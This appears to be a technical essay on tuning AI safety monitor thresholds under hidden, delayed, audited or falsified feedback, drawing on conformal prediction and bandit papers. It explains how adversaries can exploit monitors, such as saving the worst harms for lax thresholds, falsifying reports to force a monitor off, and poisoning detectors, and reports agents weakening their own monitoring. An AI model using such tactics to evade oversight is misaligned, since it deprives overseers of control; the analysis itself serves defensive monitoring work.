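With alpha = 1% and d = 5%, the monitor misses about 17% of harmful actions.

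An operator who knew d could multiply the target by it, but the estimate has to be right and stay right. With an assumed d of 5%, the adjusted target is 0.05%. If the operator discovers only 2% of misses, the true miss rate settles at 2.5% instead of 1%. The discovered share also depends on the kind of harm. An operator notices a deleted database within hours but may never notice a quiet data leak. If attackers or models shift toward harms that are harder to notice, d falls and the recorded miss rate improves.

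### Why the record can't reveal the hidden misses

More data or a cleverer estimate might seem able to recover the true rate. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that neither can do so without further assumptions. Let pi be the probability that the forecaster sees a round's outcome, and let m_obs be the miss rate in the rounds with visible outcomes. The overall miss probability then lies in this range:

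`pi m_obs ≤ P(miss) ≤ pi m_obs + (1 - pi)`

One limit is reached if none of the hidden rounds is a miss, and the other if all of them are. The economist Charles Manski derived these limits in 1989.

Tu and Giesecke also show that the data can't exclude any value in the range. For each number theta from 0 to 1, they construct a world in which hidden rounds are misses with probability theta. A hidden round leaves the same blank entry whether or not it is a miss, so the visible data have the same distribution in every world. No statistical method can distinguish these worlds, even by averaging over many rounds.

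The range is somewhat narrower for a monitor because flagged actions can't be misses. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of actions, and the operator learns the outcomes of 5% of the rest and finds that 1% of those were misses. Misses could then make up anywhere from 0.05% to 92.2% of all actions. Knowing how common harmful actions are would lower the upper bound, but that rate is hidden too.

In Tu and Giesecke's worlds, misses and correct predictions both have a real chance of becoming visible, provided that the visible rounds include some of each. So an operator needs to know how the chance of discovery depends on whether the action was a miss, not just that any miss might be discovered.

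Tu and Giesecke restore a guarantee by assuming that outcomes are *missing completely at random*, meaning that the forecaster receives each outcome with the same probability pi, regardless of the input, the history or the outcome itself. The visible rounds are then representative, and the average miss probability approaches its target at a rate proportional to 1/(pi eta T). An operator can satisfy the assumption by sampling at random from all actions, with equal probability, and updating only on those sampled. With pi = 5% and eta = 0.01, the expected number of misses beyond the target is then at most 2,020, compared with 101 under full feedback.

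If the assumption fails, the average miss rate is off by a further amount that depends on the covariance between being visible and being a miss. When misses are harder to see than other outcomes, the true miss rate is higher than the visible one. With pi = 5% and alpha = 1%, this error can reach 94 percentage points.

Tu and Giesecke tested two violations, one where feedback was more likely in hard rounds and one where it was more likely in easy rounds, and report that their method was robust to both. However, even the rounds least likely to receive feedback had a 12% chance of receiving it. That chance also depended on the average difficulty of the whole round, not on whether a particular forecast was a miss. A deployment where successful attacks are almost never discovered would be a much harder test.

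Late outcomes weaken the guarantee far less than outcomes that never arrive. Tu and Giesecke extend their guarantee to cases where every outcome arrives within a fixed number of rounds, with one of its constants multiplied by the longest delay. For a monitor with eta = 0.01 that learns every outcome within 1,000 actions, the same reasoning raises the limit on excess misses from 101 to about 1,090, however long the monitor runs.

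An operator with little feedback might also use outcomes from similar deployments. Tu and Giesecke do this with stocks, giving more weight to those whose histories resemble the target's. On hourly returns, with no feedback on the target stocks, the weighting raised coverage for the worst-covered tenth from 63.6% to 77.2%, still below the intended 90%. But past data can't establish that the other outcomes are relevant. Tu and Giesecke construct two worlds where the data available before the forecast have the same distribution, yet their method misses with probability 0 in one and 1/2 in the other.

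### Searching where earlier searches found something

A team with few auditors may send them where they have found misses before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this strategy for police patrols. Its model has one officer, two regions, and an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each region. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the region of that color. If the patrol discovers a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color. The other region contributes no data that day.

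If both regions have the same crime rate, the share of red balls almost surely converges, but to a random limit. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so one region could end up with 90% of the patrols purely because of early luck. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second region's share of patrols converges to 100%.

The urn takes a very long time to approach that limit when the rates are so close. The number of balls for the 10% region grows like the 10/11 power of the number for the 11% region, so the larger count has to grow by a factor of 10^11 for the ratio between them to shrink by a factor of ten. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime rates. Limited memory speeds up convergence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighborhoods with an urn in which each ball had a 1%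 probability of disappearing per round. The model converged on sending all patrols to one neighborhood, which should have received only 56.7% of them.

Residents report crimes regardless of where officers patrol, so including these reports weakens the feedback loop, but it doesn't remove it. If two regions have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first should receive 47.6% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it receives 46.4% if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 29% if reported crimes have a weight of 5%.

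For a monitoring team, the two regions might be code and chat, and user complaints would replace residents' reports. If audits shift toward code, the discovered share d for chat falls toward the small share of misses that users report. If chat has its own threshold, the alpha/d calculation applies to it, and the threshold loosens while chat looks safer than code in the team's records.

The remedy discounts discoveries from places that receive many inspections. After finding a crime, the officer in the modified model draws a second ball and records the crime only if the colors differ. The data therefore omit 90% of the discoveries from a region that gets 90% of patrols, and 10% of those from the other region. The share of balls then converges to the true ratio of crime rates. In 300 one-year simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing system, the corrected predictions were noisy but close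 to the correct ratio.

### When stopping the harm changes the outcome

Even a flagged action can have a misleading outcome, because the response to the flag may prevent the harm that would have shown the flag was correct. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) studied this problem by simulating clinicians acting on alerts from a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. When a simulated treatment worked, they changed the patient's recorded outcome from bad to good.

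The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't. It fell from 0.86 to 0.24, worse than guessing, as treatments became more frequent and more effective. The model and its scores never changed. Successful treatment had removed the high-scoring patients from the group with bad outcomes, leaving mainly those whom the model had missed. A hospital that relied on this measure might therefore abandon a model that was saving lives.

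A monitor tuned on false alarms could make the same mistake automatically. Suppose reviewers judge each flagged action by whether harm followed, and blocking always prevents the harm. They then record every correct flag as a false alarm. With a false-alarm target of 1%, the monitor ends up flagging 1% of all actions. If 2% of actions are harmful, at least half of the harmful actions must pass. Reviewers can avoid this when the action itself is plainly harmful, such as a command to delete backups, but some actions are harmful only because of what comes next.

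A monitor tuned on misses per action doesn't have this problem, because e_t is 0 for a flagged action whatever the reviewer decides.

One way to measure such a model is to withhold its alerts for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once the alerts are part of standard care, withholding them may put those patients at risk. For an AI agent, the operator may be able to run the blocked action in an isolated copy of the system and watch what happens.

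Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation instead. They estimate how much harm the interventions prevented and add it back. For the share of flags that were correct, the formula is:

`true precision = observed precision - (change in harm caused by the monitor) / (share of actions flagged)`

If a monitor flags 1% of actions, harm follows 10% of the flags, and interventions lowered the overall rate of harm by 0.7 percentage points, the monitor's true precision is 10% + 0.7%/1% = 80%. Estimating the 0.7 is hard because it requires measuring everything that influences both the decision to intervene and the outcome, and no test can confirm that nothing was left out.

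In simulations with a million patients, the corrected estimates closely followed the true values, while the uncorrected precision had a relative error of about 65%. But the simulated clinicians ignored information that only they could see, so the simulations didn't test the assumption most likely to fail. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas a monitor may score hundreds of steps in a single task.

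### Auditing a random share of what passed

Random audits replace the unknown d with a probability that the operator chooses. Let a_t be 1 if auditors examine round t, which happens with probability p for each action that passes. The rule becomes:

`tau_{t+1} = tau_t - eta (a_t e_t / p - alpha)`

Each discovered miss is weighted by 1/p, as in the detector of Yamada and colleagues. On average a_t e_t / p equals e_t, so the weighting removes the bias. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and the police model's correction is a variant of it.

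With weighting, p = 5% and eta = 0.01, a discovered miss lowers the threshold by about 0.2, or 20 times as much as under full feedback. The threshold can now fall as low as -eta/p, and the proof of the average bound then limits the expected number of excess misses to 1/eta + 1/p, which is 120 with these values. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this type, with the smallest audit probability in the denominator.

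This bound holds on average over the lottery. With p = 5%, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 misses all escape audit, and the threshold keeps rising until auditors find one. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) states a similar bound as if it held in every run. It can't hold in every run, because there is a positive probability that the learner never sees an outcome, and then its threshold never moves, however many errors occur.

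The bigger problem is noise, because the variance of each update grows by a factor of about 1/p. At p = 5% and the same step size, the threshold's typical error is about 4.5 times larger by the earlier approximation. Cutting the step size to a twentieth removes the extra noise, but the monitor then follows drift 20 times more slowly. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when forecasting Amazon's stock price with 10% of outcomes visible. Weighted updates with a large step size produced very wide prediction intervals, while smaller steps kept them tight and close to the target.

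The operator can reduce the noise by auditing some actions more often than others. Zhao and colleagues allow the audit probability to depend on the input and on the past, as long as it is known. This condition, called *missing at random*, is weaker than missing completely at random. Suppose 90% of misses score just below the threshold, in a band that contains 10% of the passed actions. Auditing 5% of that band and 0.56% of everything else takes about as many audits as auditing 1% throughout, and it cuts the variance of the estimated miss rate by 64%. But no action's audit probability should get too close to zero. At a probability of 0.1% and a step size of 0.01, a single discovered miss would move the threshold by 10, which is ten times its whole range.

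*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets no feedback on any decision it deploys, and gives safety monitoring of language models as an example. In each round, the learner either issues a set of possible labels or asks an expert for the true one. Over T rounds, it queries the expert at random in a fraction T^(-1/3) of them. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed in that round, and the method uses weighted totals of these results to favor the better thresholds.

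Coverage is the share of rounds in which the learner issues a set containing the true label. Over T rounds, expected coverage provably falls short of a chosen level by at most a constant times T^(-1/3). With a million rounds and 32 candidate thresholds, the learner queries in 1% of rounds, and the guaranteed shortfall is at most 4.7 percentage points. Reducing this bound to one point takes about 105 million rounds. The guarantee assumes that the learner's decisions don't affect the stream of inputs.

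The method did better in practice than the guarantee suggests. Skalse and colleagues tested it with a classifier that sorted prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy dropped from 79% on those to 59% on adversarially rewritten ones. The method used labels for about 5% of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference used labels for every prompt. The method needed somewhat larger sets to reach the same coverage, a gap Skalse and colleagues called surprisingly small.

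Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing queries adaptively can't improve on a fixed query rate in the worst case. So the 64% reduction above depends on misses being concentrated near the threshold. If they aren't, the few audits elsewhere carry very large weights, and the uneven scheme can be noisier than a uniform one.

Chase and Mehalel give another argument for randomness. They compare learners that check items at random with learners that follow a fixed rule, when both see outcomes only for the items they flag, a setting known as apple tasting. If the best available classifier makes k mistakes in T rounds, then for many problems the unavoidable number of mistakes is about k + √T with randomness and √(kT) without it. For a million rounds and k = 1,000, that is about 2,000 against 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. STAP, an older apple-tasting algorithm, already checked random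 items that it would otherwise have skipped. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) used STAP to look for errors in automatic labels that a classifier would have accepted.

### How many clean audits a low miss rate requires

Audits can also check a monitor without retuning it. Suppose a share q of the passed actions are misses. The chance that n random audits find none is (1 - q)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the share is below q, the operator needs enough clean audits to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/q:

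| Claim about passed actions | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 are misses | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 are misses | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 are misses | 29,956 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 are misses | about 3 million |

At five minutes each, 30,000 audits take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If the auditors find one miss, the same claim requires about 47,400 audits. If they recognize only 80% of the misses they examine, the claim requires 37,500 clean audits instead of 30,000. An automated auditor would be cheaper, but if it wrongly judged one harmless action in a thousand to be harmful, it would raise about 30 false findings in 30,000 audits, and a person would have to check each one.

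If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 actions still lets through about 10% of the harmful ones. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, the operator would need about 300,000 clean audits.

A system that handles 1,000 actions a day and audits 5% of them needs 600 days to collect 30,000 audits. If retuning moves the threshold during that time, the result is an average over all the thresholds used, and the current one may be laxer than most of them.

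Audits supply even less information for retuning. In the earlier rare-harm example, the target was 0.00005, so a monitor exactly on target produces one miss per 20,000 actions. Auditors who examine 5% of passed actions find one miss per 400,000 actions, or about one every 400 days at 1,000 actions a day. An operator in that position would do better to fix a strict threshold and use the audits to check it.

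## When an opponent responds to the monitor

The calculations about hidden misses assumed that nobody was trying to exploit the monitor. An oblivious adversary fixes all its actions in advance, while an adaptive adversary chooses each action after seeing how the monitor handled the earlier ones. Some opponents can also corrupt the feedback, so that the operator records misses that never happened or overlooks real ones. The opponent can also be one of the developer's own AI agents. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

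### What the average bound still covers

The long-run average bound holds against an adaptive opponent because its proof already covers every possible sequence of actions, as long as the recorded outcomes are accurate. The constant-step rule involves no randomness, so an opponent who knows the rule, the starting threshold and the scoring model can work out every future threshold. Such an opponent gains no advantage from choosing actions one at a time rather than planning them all in advance.

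An adaptive adversary may see which past misses the random audits found. The limit of 120 expected excess misses still holds if the operator decides at random whether to audit each action after it arrives, because the weighting then removes the bias regardless of what happened before.

The bound limits only the number of misses. The opponent chooses when they happen and which harmful actions they involve. The earlier example of 101 attacks in a row after ten quiet days shows how concentrated they can be. The indicator e_t is 1 whether the monitor misses a leaked test file or a deleted production database. Suppose the severity of harms ranges from 1 to 1,000, with an average of 5 among ordinary failures. Over 10,000 actions, with alpha = eta = 0.01, the bound allows 201 misses. Their total severity is about 1,000 if they are ordinary failures and 201,000 if the opponent picks the worst harm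 every time, but the recorded miss rate is the same.

The per-round guarantee fails when an opponent responds to the monitor. An opponent who knows the current threshold and has a harmful action that scores below it can choose the probability of a miss in the next round. No schedule of step sizes can prevent this, so the monitor needs either a scoring model that gives harmful actions high scores or a threshold strict enough to catch those with low scores.

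### Regret when the opponent would have acted differently

Regret compares the monitor with the best fixed threshold on the same actions, which is sensible if the actions would have been the same under any threshold. An adaptive adversary, however, would have sent different actions to a monitor with a different threshold. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that the comparison then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of choices while the learner secretly plays another. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

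Judging a monitor by its regret can even reward bad behavior. If some threshold provokes the opponent into sending only attacks that no available threshold would catch, a monitor that keeps using it will have almost no regret, because every fixed threshold does equally badly on those attacks. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as merely learning "how to make its competitors look bad," where the competitors here are the other fixed thresholds.

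Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had by playing the best fixed option from the start, with the opponent reacting to that option. For an oblivious adversary, the two definitions coincide. For an adaptive one, policy regret is the right measure, but they prove that for every learner, some adaptive adversary makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T.

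The proof starts with any option that the learner picks in round 1 with some positive probability p. If the learner picks that option, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every option in every later round. Otherwise, it assigns a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss is p(T - 1), while playing any other option from the start would have given zero loss. Ordinary regret is zero because all options have the same loss within each round.

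Suppose an opponent tests a monitor on the first day. If the threshold is 0.6, the opponent decides the system is worth attacking and sends attacks that score 0.05 forever after. At any other threshold, the opponent goes elsewhere. If the monitor starts at 0.6 and the operator never considers thresholds below 0.1, every fixed threshold under consideration would have missed the same attacks, so regret, counted in misses, is zero. Yet a monitor that started at 0.4 would have faced no attacks. Better feedback wouldn't have helped, because the operator chose the starting threshold before any feedback arrived. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for games whose state changes with play, again with zero ordinary regret.

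The impossibility depends on an opponent who never forgets. If the opponent reacts only to the current choice and the last m choices, Arora and colleagues have a remedy that works with any bandit algorithm, meaning one that sees only the loss of the option it chose. The learner holds each choice fixed for a batch of b rounds and then updates once, on the batch's average loss. If the original algorithm has regret at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most:

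`b R(T/b) + T m / b + b`

The middle term accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, which still reflect the opponent's reaction to the previous choice. After that, the opponent behaves as if the current choice had been in place all along. If the learner has a finite list of options, a suitable batch length makes policy regret grow like T^(2/3).

With 32 thresholds, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers only one round, the bound still allows an extra loss of about 0.18 per round. With a memory of 100 rounds, it allows more than the largest possible loss, so it gives no guarantee. Short memory is also an odd assumption for attackers, who can keep notes and share them. The assumption fits better when the reaction is brief, as when a user rewords a blocked request a few times and then gives up.

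The average bound has none of these problems of interpretation because it covers only the misses that happened, not what would have happened otherwise.

### Thresholds as arms of a bandit

Junyoung Yang, Kyungmin Kim and Sangdon Park nevertheless use regret to control misses against an adaptive adversary, in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K candidate thresholds and treat each as one arm of a slot machine, hence the name "bandit". In every round, the learner draws a threshold at random, favoring those that have done well. Its prediction set contains all labels that score at or above the threshold, so a higher threshold is laxer, as with tau.

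After a success, the learner receives the true label and can compute how every other threshold would have done. After a miss, it doesn't receive the label, but it can infer that all laxer thresholds would have missed too. The main algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, uses both facts.

The loss has a large part for misses and a small part for the size of the prediction set. The large part is:

- `alpha + alpha (1 - alpha)` if the set contains the true label
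- `1 - alpha (1 - alpha)` if it doesn't

With alpha = 0.1, these values are 0.19 and 0.91. The small part favors laxer thresholds among those that succeed, and it shrinks toward zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

Their central lemma states that the miss rate exceeds alpha by at most the regret per round plus a remainder that vanishes. But the proof has a gap. Part of the remainder is defined through the ratio of successes to misses, and this part simplifies to the miss rate minus alpha. The excess that the lemma is supposed to limit therefore appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels.

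The first lines of the same proof do yield a valid bound. They compare the learner with the strictest threshold, which never misses, and give:

`(1 - alpha)(1 - 2 alpha) (miss rate) ≤ (regret)/T + D`

D is the average difference, in the small part of the loss, between the strictest threshold and the thresholds used. The factor on the left is the gap between the two values above, which is 0.72 when alpha = 0.1.

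Arora and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to this use of regret. The strictest threshold has no misses on any actions, so it doesn't matter that the opponent would have acted differently against it. But under the repaired bound, if regret per round and D both go to zero, the miss rate also goes to zero rather than to alpha. The large part of the loss adds a fixed amount per miss, so alpha doesn't work as a long-run target, and the monitor would drift toward flagging nearly everything.

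With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, the largest term in the regret bound alone allows a miss rate of about 60%. Reducing that term to one percentage point takes about 180 million rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on image classification (ImageNet) and on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections (Airfoil Self-Noise). With a target of 10% and 50,000 rounds, these were the average miss rates over 50 runs:

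| Task | Stable data | Shifting data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 200 thresholds | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Airfoil Self-Noise, 20 thresholds | 5.4% | 7.2% |

Performance in practice was thus far better than the theorem guarantees, although the miss rate on ImageNet ended above the target. Extending the ImageNet runs to 70,000 rounds lowered the miss rate on stable data to 11.6% and raised the average set size from 47 labels to 55, the direction that the repaired bound predicts. At a target of 30%, however, the miss rate rose slightly and the sets shrank, so these runs are too short to be conclusive. Using the extra information about other thresholds clearly helped. At a target of 15% on stable ImageNet data, OCP-Unlock+ missed 17.3%, compared with 21.4% for a version that learned only about the threshold it had drawn.

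None of these tests included an opponent. On ImageNet, the scoring formula changed every 10,000 rounds, and on the airfoil data, the inputs changed after the first third of the stream. Both changes followed a schedule, regardless of what the learner did. The theorem covers adaptive adversaries, but the experiments show only how the method performs under drift.

The method also requires feedback after every round on whether it missed a harmful action. Like the algorithm of Ge and colleagues, it therefore depends on every miss being discovered, which is least likely when the person behind the action wants to hide it.

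### False reports

Suppose someone can falsify the outcomes. Over T rounds, let H be the number of real misses recorded as correct decisions and I the number of invented misses. The operator knows which actions the monitor flagged and can discard any report of a miss among them, so invented misses can only concern actions that passed.

The update rule now runs on the recorded misses, which number the true misses minus H plus I. Adding up the updates as before gives:

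`(true misses) - alpha T = (tau_1 - tau_{T+1}) / eta + H - I`

The threshold still can't fall below -eta, because when it is at or below 0 the monitor flags everything and the operator accepts no reports of misses. True misses therefore exceed the target by at most (1 + eta)/eta + H - I. If C reports are false, they raise this limit by at most C, and by exactly C only if all of them hide real misses.

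With alpha = eta = 0.01, an opponent who hides 1,000 misses in a million rounds can raise the upper bound on the average miss rate from 1.01% to 1.11%. If C grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its effect on the average approaches zero. If the opponent can falsify a constant share of rounds, say 0.5%, the long-run miss rate can be as high as 1.5%.

Limiting hidden misses as a share of all misses is much weaker than limiting them as a share of all rounds. In the earlier case where 95% of misses stayed hidden, the true miss rate settled at 20%. This matches the formula, since hidden misses then make up 19% of all rounds.

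A few false reports of misses are enough to make the monitor too strict. Suppose harm is rare and reviewers wrongly record as misses 2% of the harmless actions that passed. The recorded miss rate is then 0.02 times the share of actions that pass. To bring it down to a target of 1%, the rule tightens the threshold until only half of all actions pass. An opponent might aim for this to get the operator to switch the monitor off.

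*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* found the same effect in forecasting. In its test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, random errors in the feedback made the prediction sets grow until they contained nearly all the classes. Its general theorem also allows more damage per false report than the sum above, up to 2 - alpha for each invented miss. The bound is higher because the basic forecasting rule accepts reports of impossible errors, such as a miss by a set that contains every label. These reports can push the threshold far outside its range, from which it returns slowly. The paper's first remedy filters them out, much as the operator above does with flagged actions.

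Its second remedy is to test the feedback. In some rounds the forecaster issues the full set or an empty one, so the correct report, "miss" or not, is known in advance. It then uses the false reports it catches to correct the others. In the experiments with random feedback errors, this brought the error rate close to its target. For errors that an opponent chooses, the proof assumes that the feedback rarely switches between honest and false, so that one test is informative about the rounds after it. With plain updates or filtering alone, the bound keeps a term that never vanishes. A safety team could test its reviewers with harmless imitations of attacks, with known answers, to avoid letting real attacks through.

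Random audits increase the damage a false report can do. At an audit probability of p = 5%, hiding one miss that the auditors have found lowers the weighted count by 20, so 100 falsified audits can make room for about 2,000 extra misses. If an opponent has to decide which misses to hide before knowing which ones the auditors will examine, only about five of 100 choices affect an audit. Each of those lowers the count by 20, so the expected total reduction is back to 100.

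Bandit theory calls these two cases strong and weak corruption. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study the strong case, where the opponent sees the learner's choice before falsifying its result. Their learner picks from K options, each described by d numbers, and is given a limit C on the total corruption. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most about √(dT log K) + dC. With the usual weights of 1/p, an opponent could save its corruption for rarely chosen options, so Di and Gu use bounded weights instead.

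An earlier lower bound, which Di and Gu's result matches, shows that the term dC is unavoidable in general. A false report can therefore worsen a bandit learner's performance by up to about d times as much as it worsens the simple update rule's. However, the lower bound uses d unrelated options, so it doesn't rule out a better result for monitors, whose thresholds are closely related because a harmful action that passes one also passes every laxer one.

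### How far poisoned data can move a detector

Even without access to the feedback, an opponent can influence a detector by supplying honest-looking data. With alpha = eta = 0.01, the update rule lets each harmless action loosen the threshold by at most the usual 0.0001.

Detectors that learn what is normal from unlabelled traffic are more exposed. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector that flags any point farther than a fixed radius from the centroid, a running average of past data. Points that the detector accepts update the centroid. Assuming that the opponent always knows the detector's exact state, they derived limits on how far the centroid can move in a chosen direction, measured in radii.

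Let n be the number of points used to compute the initial average, i the number of points the opponent has supplied, nu the opponent's share of the data, and phi a cap on the false-alarm rate. The last column below uses n = 1,000 and phi = 1%.

| Setting | Limit on the movement | Needed to move one radius |
|---|---|---|
| Detector remembers everything, all new data hostile | ln(1 + i/n) | 1,719 points |
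| Each new point has weight 1/n, all new data hostile | i/n | 1,000 points |
| Weight 1/n, share nu hostile | nu/(1 - nu), on average | 50% of the data |
| The same, with a false-alarm cap | (nu + phi(1 - nu)) / ((1 - nu)(1 - phi)), on average | 49.5% of the data |

The first two rows show the same tradeoff between shrinking and constant steps. A detector with full memory gives each new point less weight than the last, so an attacker needs about 19,000 hostile points to move it three radii. With constant weights, the attacker needs 3,000. But the detector with full memory also adapts slowly to legitimate change.

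Limiting the opponent's share of the data, nu, gives a much stronger guarantee because it holds however long the attack lasts. At each step, hostile data push the centroid outward by nu/n radii on average, and honest data pull it back by (1 - nu)/n times the distance it has already moved. These effects balance when the centroid has moved nu/(1 - nu) radii, so an opponent with 5% of the data can move it by only about 0.053 radii on average.

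This calculation assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest data, including points that fall outside the radius after the centroid moves. Otherwise, a successful push would exclude some honest data from learning and make the next push easier. The false-alarm cap addresses this by having the operator restore a safe earlier state and suspend learning if the detector would flag more than a share phi of honest data. At a 1% cap, the limit for an opponent with 5% of the data rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. The proof also requires the honest data to come from one fixed distribution, symmetric about the starting centroid, so it doesn't cover a detector that faces drift and poisoning together. An opponent who can create accounts cheaply may also control more than a small share of the traffic.

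Those limits apply to one kind of detector. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for certifying how well a learner that updates after each data point resists poisoning. It assumes that each point has a fixed probability of coming from the opponent, and that the opponent sees everything the learner has done. Earlier certificates for trained models mostly assumed that the opponent poisoned a dataset once, before training.

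Any function that assigns a number to each possible state of the learner gives an upper limit on the opponent's long-run average harm. For every state and every hostile point the opponent might choose, we add the harm in that state to the expected change in the number after the next update. The largest such sum is the limit. It holds because, as in the average bound, the changes in the number cancel over a long run except for the first and last values. The hard part is finding a function that gives a low limit.

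Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, assuming the honest data comes from a fixed distribution. They used the limits to choose settings such as the amount of noise to add during learning, trading some accuracy on honest data for a lower worst case. They leave other learning algorithms to future work, so an operator who retrains a large neural network on user feedback can't yet calculate a limit this way.

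## Why a stable threshold need not be a safe one

The harmful actions that a monitor lets through do the same damage whether or not its threshold has converged. To get from "the threshold converges" to "the monitor is safe", an operator needs five premises:

1. The threshold converges.
2. At its limit, the measured error rate equals the target.
3. The measured error rate equals the true rate of harm.
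4. That rate of harm is tolerable.
5. The harm done before the threshold gets there is tolerable.

The theorems in the earlier sections concern the first two. The other three depend on what the operator measures, how much harm a miss does and where the monitor starts.

### How each premise can fail

Without convergence, a monitor can meet its target exactly and still leave long periods with no protection, as the useless monitor from the section on definitions does. On stable traffic, though, the premise that the threshold converges has the firmest support of the five, because Robbins and Monro's conditions guarantee convergence and an operator can test several of them on a log. A monitor can also be safe without converging, for instance when the right threshold drifts and the monitor follows it.

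A threshold can converge to a value that doesn't meet the target. Suppose the target miss rate is 1%, which requires a threshold of 0.2, but the operator never lets the threshold fall below 0.3, to limit the reviewers' workload. If 3% of harmful actions score below 0.3, a threshold updated with shrinking steps converges to 0.3, and the monitor misses that 3%. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the recorded miss rate stays at three times the target.

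No such warning appears when the records are wrong. Suppose reviewers follow a list of harms that doesn't mention agents leaking passwords through file names. If three-quarters of the misses are such leaks, then when the recorded miss rate settles at 1%, the true rate is 4%. Misses that nobody discovers have the same effect. Testing reviewers with harmless imitations of attacks can expose these gaps, but only for the kinds of harm that someone thought to imitate.

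The target rate may be intolerable even if the monitor meets it exactly. A team that sees 1,000 harmful actions a month might accept ten misses and set alpha at 1%. If the deployment grows a hundredfold, the same threshold and the same miss rate produce 1,000 misses a month. The natural reply is that alpha is the operator's own choice, so it can follow from a budget:

`alpha = (tolerable harm per month) / (harmful actions per month × average harm per miss)`

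That calculation is sound as long as someone updates it and the misses are about as severe as predicted. An opponent who saves the worst actions for when the monitor's threshold is loose makes the misses more severe than predicted.

Finally, a threshold that converges to a safe value may still allow too many misses on the way. If it starts at 0.9 and the right value is 0.5, a constant step of 0.01 allows about 0.4/0.01 = 40 misses beyond the target before the threshold gets there. Forty rude replies may not matter, but a single deleted production database might end the deployment before the threshold converges. The operator can avoid most of these excess misses by starting at the strictest setting, where the running total of misses never exceeds the target by more than one, but this causes many false alarms at first. A strict start doesn't help after a sudden shift, because the threshold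 then has to adjust from its current value.

### A false-alarm target that the monitor meets perfectly

The gap between measured error and true harm is widest when the monitor tunes itself on false alarms. Suppose harmless actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share s^k of harmful actions score below any value s in that range. A larger k means a better scoring model, because harmful actions score closer to 1. The operator sets a false-alarm target of 1%, and the monitor updates its threshold using only harmless actions.

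At threshold tau, a harmless action sets off a false alarm with probability 1 - tau. This equals 1% at exactly one threshold, 0.99. If the data are i.i.d. and the steps shrink suitably, the threshold converges almost surely to 0.99 and the false-alarm probability converges to 1%. The number k appears nowhere in this calculation, so the monitor settles at the same place however bad the scoring model is. The share of harmful actions missed there is 0.99^k:

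| k | Chance that a harmful action outscores a harmless one | Harmful actions missed at 0.99 | False-alarm rate needed to miss only 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 5% | 1.0% |

The second column gives the area under the ROC curve. The monitor with a value of 99% still misses more than a third of harmful actions, because the area averages performance over all thresholds and the monitor uses only one, at the far end of the range.

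Suppose attackers learn to disguise their actions, so that k falls from 300 to 3. In a million actions of which 1,000 are harmful, false alarms stay at about 10,000 and the threshold doesn't move, but the monitor catches only about 30 harmful actions, down from about 950. Reviewers would notice that drop, but they would see the same drop if the attackers had mostly gone away.

A false-alarm target is useful for keeping the reviewers' workload predictable. It can also support a safety claim if the operator separately measures how many harmful actions score below 0.99 and repeats the measurement as attacks change. The evidence for safety then comes from that measurement, and convergence shows only that the threshold will stay near 0.99.

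Tuning on misses causes the opposite problem. With k = 3 and a target of missing 1% of harmful actions, the threshold settles at 0.215, where the monitor flags 78% of harmless traffic. Few operators would keep such a strict threshold for long, even though it is stable.

### When people respond to the threshold

So far the traffic in this example has not depended on the threshold. In practice, attackers may send more when a monitor is lax, and users may reword requests when it is strict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study this kind of feedback, in which a prediction changes what it predicts, in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank judges an applicant likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

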